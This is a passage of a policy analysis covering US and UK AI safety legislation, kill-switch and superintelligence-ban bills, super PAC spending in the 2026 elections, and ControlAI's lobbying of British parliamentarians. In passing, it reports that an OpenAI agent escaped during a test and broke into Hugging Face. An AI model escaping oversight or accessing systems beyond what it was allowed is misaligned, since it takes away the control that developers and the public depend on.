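In exchange, section 9(b) forbids states to "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, despite the word "new". States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

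This is close to the trade Bullock had wanted, and he called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying* quotes him alongside eight other organisations. Most of the safety groups quoted there praised the bill without quite endorsing it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, for instance, said it was meaningfully better than the draft but that important issues remained. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits, called it the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready.

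That timing problem was also one of ARI's main objections. Section 9(b) would have applied at once, while developers would have had a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. For much of that year, no state or federal law would have required a framework. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that preemption would never expire, that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations, and that laboratories would still be the first to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

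The narrowing of preemption between June and July is probably the best evidence that safety groups have affected a federal AI bill. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited input from researchers, experts and civil society advocates. But unions, state legislators and Lieu's commission had attacked the same clause, and the sponsors have not said whose comments led to which changes.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won control of Congress, Trahan published a new summary that changed the clause to floor preemption, under which the federal law would override weaker state rules and leave more protective ones in force. A state could then add to the federal rules, as Illinois added audits to California's model. Courts would still have to decide which law was more protective if, for example, a state required faster incident reports but covered fewer companies.

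The change removes much of what the industry wanted from the bill, since companies could still face different rules in different states. Obernolte has long argued for a single national standard, and it is unclear whether he will accept the change. On the same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for another bipartisan safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

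### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Kill Switch Act would require much less than the FRONTIER Act. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company without working controls could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million.

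ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI, the AI Policy Network and ControlAI backed the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. These groups have very different goals; ControlAI, for example, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

The bill might not have applied to the incident its sponsors cited. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers incidents outside structured testing, and systems that a company offers to others and that earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI's agent ran partly on an unreleased model and escaped during a test. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical incident, and its emergency orders can apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

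Thierer also doubts that officials could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack, and he expects that the bill would lead companies to meet the government's minimum and then stop competing on safety. The second objection assumes that companies compete on safety more now than they would under a legal minimum. It also applies less to a shutdown switch than to most safety rules, since a company with a working switch has already done most of what the law could require.

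### Audits or a ban

A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need the department's approval before deployment. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The approval requirement and criminal penalties resemble those in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill.

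The bill's named supporters include employees of the companies it would restrict. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that nobody should be "playing such games".

In early December a new group called Irreplaceable began spending at least $1 million on a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. The old argument for waiting was instead that legislators should delay while the technology advanced.

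Groups that favour audits base their proposals on what Congress might pass. Nat Purser of AVERI sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, because voters are paying attention and state laws have increased the pressure. Audits would also let the government see what is happening inside the laboratories. Bullock's point about capacity applies here, because a government that has never supervised an AI company would struggle to enforce a pause. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, argues that competing verifiers can update their tests faster than legislators can update a law.

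The weakness of this position is that audits only work if auditors know what to look for. In the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Purser says models are getting harder to oversee as they become more powerful. She offers this as a reason to require audits, but it is also a reason to doubt that an auditor could vouch for a system much more capable than today's. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. By that comparison, auditing the companies' safety procedures would not make the pursuit acceptable.

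A ban on superintelligence would be hard to define, because models already exceed people at some tasks and officials would have to decide which abilities make a system superintelligent. Enforcing it abroad would be even harder. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that China would not stop, and that Lieu agreed that slowing development was not an option. Both still supported a kill switch. Sanders says the United States and China could negotiate limits, as Reagan and Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. Those limits depended on inspections, and nobody has yet agreed on how to inspect AI development.

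The two programmes are less opposed than their slogans, because a pause would need a register of developers, outside inspectors and a legal power to stop a model, and the FRONTIER Act would create all three. They conflict over how soon dangerous systems will arrive. Audits can build towards stricter rules if those systems are a decade away, but a group that spends 2027 negotiating audit terms may have chosen the wrong bill if the systems could arrive before the first auditors are licensed.

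### The voluntary accord of September 2026

The heads of the leading laboratories seemed to move closer to the pause campaigners' position in September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on the 12th calling for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Trump replied that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. A few days later, 107 House Democrats asked him to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

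The result was an accord rather than a law. Trump signed it on 29 September with Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

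Companies may therefore have outside auditors long before any federal law requires them, which is more than safety groups had won from Congress in three years. But the accord has no licences, fines or emergency orders like those in the FRONTIER Act, and because it is voluntary, a company can leave when it becomes inconvenient. Bullock's worry that auditors will compete to please their clients also applies more strongly when no law sets the auditors' duties.

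### The Democratic Congress

Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will die. Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before then. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the end of November the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had not published the new text. A narrower provision in the House version of the 2027 defence act may have a better chance of passing. It would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents, with whistleblower protections.

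Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They can schedule hearings and pass bills in the House without Republican support. They need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and so at least four Republicans. They would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by Trump if every member voted. A bill will therefore probably need his consent, and preemption is one of the few things Democrats can offer in exchange.

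Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Lieu joins the party's House leadership in January and is drafting another bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been revising a safety bill from 2023. Politico reported that drafts made companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

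At a Washington conference on 1 December, Fiefia, Alan Butler (a privacy advocate) and the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association disagreed about almost everything to do with preemption. Fiefia attacked a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", although the FRONTIER Act as introduced had no time limit. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia was not confident of a comprehensive federal law within 12 months. Butler did not expect one either, and the head of the industry association expected some movement but doubted that it would go far.

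## Campaign spending by AI safety groups in the 2026 elections

AI safety groups began to finance election campaigns after parts of the AI industry did. In August 2025 a super PAC network called Leading the Future launched with about $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology donors. The network supports light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Later that year Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart set up Public First, a rival network that backs candidates who favour stricter rules.

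### Copying the crypto industry

Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The two share a strategist and two large donors, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, and $40 million helping a Republican to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of cryptocurrency who chaired the Banking Committee. The advertisements were about local voters' concerns and rarely about cryptocurrency. The spending could also influence legislators Fairshake had not targeted, because they could see what had happened to Brown and decide to keep quiet.

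Leading the Future also set up two super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. American Mission advertised Chris Gober, a Texas candidate, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs.

Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model". Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function" for Public First. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, gave a similar reason for his donations. He said he did not want politicians to feel they had to stay silent about AI (Curi 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

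Within months, Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, identified a weakness in this copy of Fairshake. Fairshake had faced little organised anger because only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency. Many more people had opinions about AI, and those opinions were becoming more negative.

### Who pays for the pro-regulation groups

Public First consists of four organisations. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), does policy advocacy and funds three super PACs: Public First, which is nonpartisan; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and had given it $40 million by the autumn, on the condition that the money not be used on elections. The super PACs' named donors include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,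 who gave $1 million; Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000; and Jan Leike, Anthropic's alignment lead.

Public First wants both parties to support AI safety. In July it announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

The newer groups have different origins. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). By October it had raised $11.7 million, including money for its own 501(c)(4). Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy founded Tomorrow Together in September. It spent $6.5 million: $4 million against four House Republicans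 and $2.5 million against two Republican senators.

In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) puts both newer groups among the "AI populists", who care most about who controls the technology. She classes Public First as AI safety because its supporters think advanced AI could be catastrophic. The distinction is not exact, since Guardrails takes money from AI researchers, some of whom may fear extinction as much as any Public First donor does, and Curi calls Guardrails an AI safety group.

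| Group | Main sources of money | Aim | From the existential-risk movement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First network | Amodei, AI researchers, undisclosed donors; Anthropic for work outside elections | Binding rules for frontier developers, backed by both parties | Yes |
| Dream NYC | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street | Elect Alex Bores in New York | Closely allied |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple | Elect supporters of AI regulation | An outside ally |
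| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, teachers' unions, parents | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates | Mostly not |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | Make AI regulation a Democratic issue | No |

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for an open, safely Democratic House seat in Manhattan.

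The first advertisement, in late 2025, attacked the RAISE Act and said groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried were backing Bores. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* calls that claim inaccurate. Bores had taken donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement Bankman-Fried had also funded before his arrest. Later advertisements left out AI and attacked Bores on a subject that angers Democrats more, his former job at Palantir, a software company with contracts for immigration enforcement. Bores answered that he had left Palantir because of its immigration enforcement work, and pointed out that a Palantir co-founder was a donor to Leading the Future.

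The attacks on Bores helped him at first. He was far behind the leaders of a crowded field in November 2025, and being the AI industry's first target brought him attention and money. Anthropic employees alone had given his campaign $168,500 by February 2026. Public First then spent about $15 million supporting him, nearly twice the roughly $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher in June 2026. Public First had spent more on him than Protect Our Future spent in 2022 on Carrick Flynn, who also lost.

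According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Voters who wanted strict rules therefore did not need to choose Bores. Leading the Future removed a candidate who knew the subject unusually well, but the seat still went to a supporter of regulation, so the spending could have been worthwhile only as a warning to other politicians.

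The warning backfired on Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. The network's filings showed no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Their outlet, Transformer, had helped to stir up the protest inside OpenAI, so they were not detached observers, but the filings are public.

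The race, for one of 435 House seats, also accounted for 42% of the two networks' spending on the year's primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that they spent $50.7 million in total, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores.

### What the win rates mean

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates supported by Public First, the safety network, won in November (59%). Leading the Future, the industry network, won at least 41 of its 48 races (85%), with two still uncalled when NDTV Profit published the count. The gap between these rates overstates Leading the Future's relative success because it doesn't account for where the group spent.

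Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted its races by how competitive they were and found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A super PAC can raise its success rate as high as it likes by adding safe seats. Small gifts to sure winners do earn goodwill, but the resulting success rate doesn't show outsiders whether the advertisements changed any votes.

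Leading the Future spread its money in much the same way. By Gage's count, it entered three competitive races in the general election, and its candidates lost all three. The largest was for the Senate in South Carolina, where it and a closely linked super PAC supported the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

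Results for candidates backed by the safety network Public First mostly split by party. Democrats Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Scott Wiener in California, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Brian Poindexter in Ohio won. Republicans Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida lost, though Republican Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida's 25th district, Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom the industry network Leading the Future had supported in his primary.

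Rutinel and Wiener are probably Public First's most valuable winners. Both wrote major state AI laws before the network existed, so their views don't depend on its money. Leading the Future can be less sure that the candidates it backed will support its positions. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. It also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

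### Why the published totals disagree

Public First says it put more than $63 million into the midterms. In October, Curi reported $48 million for the whole safety side. Transformer's campaign finance tracker showed $44.4 million for all pro-regulation groups on 6 November, according to Gage. These figures seem to conflict, because Public First is only one network within the safety movement.

| Total | What it counts | When |
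|---|---|---|
| Over $63 million | Public First's own figure for its spending on the midterms | After the election |
| $48 million | AI safety groups plus individual donors, such as researchers | Mid-October |
| $44.4 million | Independent expenditures by Public First, its allies, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | 6 November |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending, as given by NDTV Profit | After the election |
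| $27.9 million | Independent expenditures by the pro-industry groups | 6 November |
| $79 million | AI super PACs on every side, in 68 House and Senate races | 5 November |

The tracker's figures cover only independent expenditures, which are payments, mostly for advertising, that support or oppose a named federal candidate. Super PACs must report these to the Federal Election Commission. The figures exclude salaries, polling, advertisements about AI policy in general, and gifts to other committees. In October, for example, Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener. Public First can fairly count this as its own spending, but the other super PAC would report the advertisements. These exclusions probably explain most of the gap between $63 million and $44.4 million.

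Leading the Future's two totals probably differ for the same reasons. The money for Donalds went to a state race, which federal figures leave out, and the network also funds a 501(c)(4) called Build American AI.

Reported spending differs by source, even for a single race. The tracker shows $3.2 million for Graham in South Carolina, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports nearly $4.1 million and Stan reports $4.8 million from two linked super PACs.

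The pro-regulation side outspent Leading the Future by $44.4 million to $27.9 million in reported candidate spending and by $63 million to $54 million in the broader totals. Elon Musk spent far more than either side, putting more than $445 million into the election.

### Money in a wave year

Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. In such a year, nearly any group that supports Democrats or attacks Republicans will have an impressive record.

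Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had the most impressive record, with all 11 of the candidates they opposed reportedly losing. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, however, so the 11 candidates were ten people, nine of them Republicans. The tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. His defeat is the most interesting result because a swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain it, though it is only one seat.

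The wave alone would also have produced the split in Public First's results. If the group's advertisements had been decisive, some of the Republicans it backed who lost should have won. The advertisements may still have improved their results. Testing this would require comparing them with similar Republicans in similar districts who had no such support, and 17 candidates are too few for a precise answer.

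Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of it had gone to primaries, where a swing between the parties matters much less. Primaries are therefore a better place to look for an effect, but the evidence there is mixed. Bores lost despite $15 million in support. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, had $1.6 million in support from Public First and narrowly beat a progressive challenger. The race was close enough that the money could well have changed the result.

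Candidates also campaigned against the technology industry on their own initiative. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about technology and accountability, and cites estimates that about $60 million was spent on these advertisements. Tech Oversight wants Democrats to keep up this message, so it has a reason to exaggerate the trend. But if its count is even roughly right, voters heard the argument mainly from the campaigns. In Ohio, cryptocurrency super PACs spent $64 million trying to keep Husted in office against Sherrod Brown, but Brown won. Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million, shared between Ohio and Kansas, can hardly have been the main reason.

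Polls don't show clearly how much AI mattered in the elections. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, reports that AI and data centres ranked 19th among issues in a New York Times/Siena survey. These results can both be true, because people readily agree that a subject matters when a pollster names it, but put the economy first when they have to choose. A Republican technology consultant quoted by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* thought the Iran war and its domestic effects had mattered more, with AI an added burden on the party.

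Public anger about AI was not mainly about extinction. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and many candidates talked about electricity bills and jobs. Existential-risk organisations gained allies from this, but people who oppose a local data centre may have no opinion on audits of frontier models.

The spending may affect sitting legislators more than it affected votes. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members would now fear going against voters more than they feared industry money. Eliosoff had hoped the spending would have this effect. But Leading the Future still had over $20 million after the election and says it is planning for 2028. Its spokesman also noted that any AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. A network that only wants to stop laws can succeed even if it loses most of its races.

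### The undisclosed donors

Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs without disclosing who had provided it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* infers that the money must have come from donors other than Anthropic. Anthropic was the nonprofit's only publicly known donor at the time, and it had barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections.

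Transformer found this ironic, since Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policy issues. By contrast, Leading the Future's super PACs, on the opposing side, disclosed all their donors at that point and took no money from a 501(c)(4), although Build American AI almost certainly had undisclosed donors of its own.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Cohen, who had given his $500,000 openly, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard", and he was right. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, told the Los Angeles Times (*'I got crushed'*, 2026) that anonymous political money had become "very normalized". Transformer conceded that the two kinds of transparency serve different purposes. Companies disclose how they test their models so that outsiders can spot dangers, while donor disclosure helps voters spot corruption.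 A group can consistently care about how companies disclose their testing while following the ordinary rules on disclosing its own donors.

Anonymous donations are common, but that is a poor defence here, because a voter in Manhattan could not tell whether the donors were worried academics or shareholders in an AI company that would benefit from rules on its rivals. Public First Action could have removed the doubt by taking election money only from people willing to be named, though it might have raised less.

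### Anthropic's money

Anthropic builds the kind of models that Public First wants to regulate, and it is the largest known donor to the network's nonprofit. One worry is that the movement will come to prefer rules that suit Anthropic. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, is among those who accuse the leading AI companies of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules for their own benefit. Another worry is that groups which depend on Anthropic, or on its wealthy staff, will be too lenient with it. The money also makes a dispute about catastrophic risk look to outsiders like a quarrel between competitors. The Los Angeles Times, for example, described one of the two networks as linked to Anthropic and the other as linked to OpenAI.

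Anthropic bans the use of its gifts for elections, but the gifts can still indirectly increase Public First Action's election spending. If the company pays for polling, staff and policy advertisements, the group can send more of its other donors' money to the super PACs.

Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a group that wants less money in politics, offered a more practical defence in The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. He would prefer that none of these super PACs existed, but since the Supreme Court allows them, he would rather have some of the money supporting regulation. The researchers who donate also don't always want what their employers want. OpenAI staff helped cut off Brockman's donation to Leading the Future, and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works at OpenAI, donates to pro-regulation candidates and supports a ban on superintelligence.

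The New Republic reported that one Anthropic researcher resigned publicly, with a post saying his colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". But the independence of individuals is little evidence of how Public First would behave if it wanted a law that Anthropic opposed.

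## Lobbying in Britain, the European Union and other countries

In Britain, Cambridge's existential-risk researchers first tried to interest Parliament in future generations generally rather than in a particular danger. Students working with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations, which launched publicly in January 2018. An APPG is an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers with no power over legislation, and outside organisations often do its office work. CSER provided this group's secretariat and hoped for better discussion of future generations, "and hence existential risk".

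The group's stated aims were milder. FDSD's *All parties for tomorrow* (2018) lists them as raising awareness of long-term issues, bringing longer-term thinking into decisions and encouraging cross-party talks on short-termism. Hanton, the co-founder of a charity for intergenerational fairness, noticed at the launch that the organisers came mainly from existential-risk research (*New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations*, 2018). The broad theme let politicians join without saying anything about extinction, and the group could still hold a meeting on AI safety that July.

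Lord Bird, who founded the magazine *The Big Issue*, introduced a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill in 2019. Much like the Welsh law of 2015, it would have created a commissioner for future generations and required public bodies to consider the long term, but across the whole country. The bill never became law. In its submission to REF, the assessment that helps to decide how much research money British universities get, Cambridge credits the centre with inspiring the campaign for the bill. But universities have an obvious reason to claim such influence, and Wales had already provided the model.

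The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, worked mainly with officials on changes that needed no new law. Its 2021 report *Future Proof*, written with Toby Ord, recommended a government chief risk officer, better planning for extreme risks and stronger biosecurity. In December 2022 the government's resilience framework created a head of resilience, a role close to the proposed chief risk officer. The government published a new biological security strategy in June 2023 and voluntary guidance on gene synthesis screening in October 2024. Ministers had many other reasons to make these changes after COVID-19, but the think tank had specific proposals ready when they acted.

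### How ControlAI briefs legislators

ControlAI, a nonprofit City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* lists Jaan Tallinn among the backers of, talks about extinction from the start. It began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. One of its policy advisers, García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes the method, which runs roughly as follows:

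1. Staff email parliamentarians, including many who have shown no interest in AI, and keep writing until they get an answer.
2. Usually two of them attend a 45-minute meeting.
3. They show the politician the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and its list of signatories, because the same warning from an unknown campaigner would carry little weight.
4. They explain that engineers train AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line. They point out that the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft have to demonstrate safety first.
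5. They ask the politician to support a public statement and to suggest a colleague they could meet.

About 80–85% of the parliamentarians knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot. An MP typically has three to five staff, most of them busy with constituents' problems, so nobody has time to read research papers. One staffer said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. Another interrupted to ask what a parliamentarian could do about the problem, and García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier in conversations.

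By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported the statement. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* puts the rate a year later at about 48.5%. The analysis is by two members of a community that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. The rate rightly excludes politicians who supported the campaign before their meeting. But it covers only people who agreed to meet, and they were probably more receptive than those who ignored the emails.

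By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories and had held more than 160 meetings. If 48.5% of about 160 meetings produced a signature, meetings account for about 78 signatories, so perhaps a third joined some other way. García Martínez says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that growth sped up after the first 40 or 50 signatories, when supporters began introducing colleagues. Emails from the public had much less effect. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000, which brought in an estimated five to ten signatories.

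### How fast is fast?

lgonza and a co-author call this one of the fastest and most efficient advocacy campaigns they found in recent British politics. They compare it with eight others, three of which also asked national politicians for support and kept a usable count.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, superintelligence | 125 MPs, peers and members of devolved legislatures | 16 months by lgonza's count, 20 from the first briefings | 7.8 or 6.3 |
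| Zero Hour, climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| People's Pledge, EU referendum | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask, climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

The comparison favours ControlAI because it counts every kind of parliamentarian equally. Of the 125 parliamentarians, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, and only about 46 are MPs. ControlAI gained between two and three MPs a month, about the same as Zero Hour and far fewer than the People's Pledge.

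The case for the efficiency of ControlAI's campaign is stronger. About three staff worked on it in Britain, while Friends of the Earth, which ran The Big Ask, had 120 to 150 staff in total. ControlAI's subject was also much less familiar than climate change or Europe. But The Big Ask sought a law and the People's Pledge sought a referendum, and both eventually got what they sought.

### What the signatories endorse

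The British statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on the risk of extinction, says superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. It does not call for a ban, so someone who only wants audits could sign it, as could someone who wants to stop superintelligence altogether. Staff and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". People did sign, though it probably helped that the sentence reports other people's opinion.

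ControlAI then used the relationships to argue for a ban on superintelligence. It drafted a bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*), and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026. Within a week, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This count is a better measure of support for a ban than the 125.

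The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, and restrict the "precursors" that could help someone build it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers an AI system able to seriously damage national security because it can subvert or displace the human authorities responsible. This definition avoids disputes about which test scores make a system superintelligent, but an official would have to decide whether a system could do these things before anyone had finished building it. The bill's effect would therefore depend almost entirely on how the government defines and polices the precursors.

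### What the government has done

The Labour government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* complained that about 20 months later there was no bill or consultation. There was still no bill in early December 2026, and Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has not set a date for one.

Sobel's bill had little chance of becoming law because it is a private member's bill, one introduced by a legislator outside the government, and these rarely pass without the government's help. On the day Sobel introduced it, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support the bill but were considering narrower measures on national security.

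ControlAI's supporters also tried to amend a government bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In March 2026 Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed letting a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI advised on the text. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. The government rejected it, arguing that Britain could not simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere (TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*).

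In October the government added its own AI clause instead. Descriptions of it differ widely. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a broad power to inspect developers anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. Miller, who wants tougher rules, says in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information after an incident in which someone has lost "oversight or control" of an AI agent. The MP Chi Onwurah asked what sort of incident the clause would cover, and the minister said he might need to send her an answer later. The bill had not passed by the end of November.

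The clause is the closest thing ControlAI has to a legislative result, but Miller reports that many people attribute it to OpenAI's agent breaking into Hugging Face in July. However, the campaign had put loss of control on Parliament's agenda before the incident, and its supporters had an amendment ready.

Ministers have given several reasons for not going further. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in September that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". One of his reasons was that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but no law forbids the training itself.

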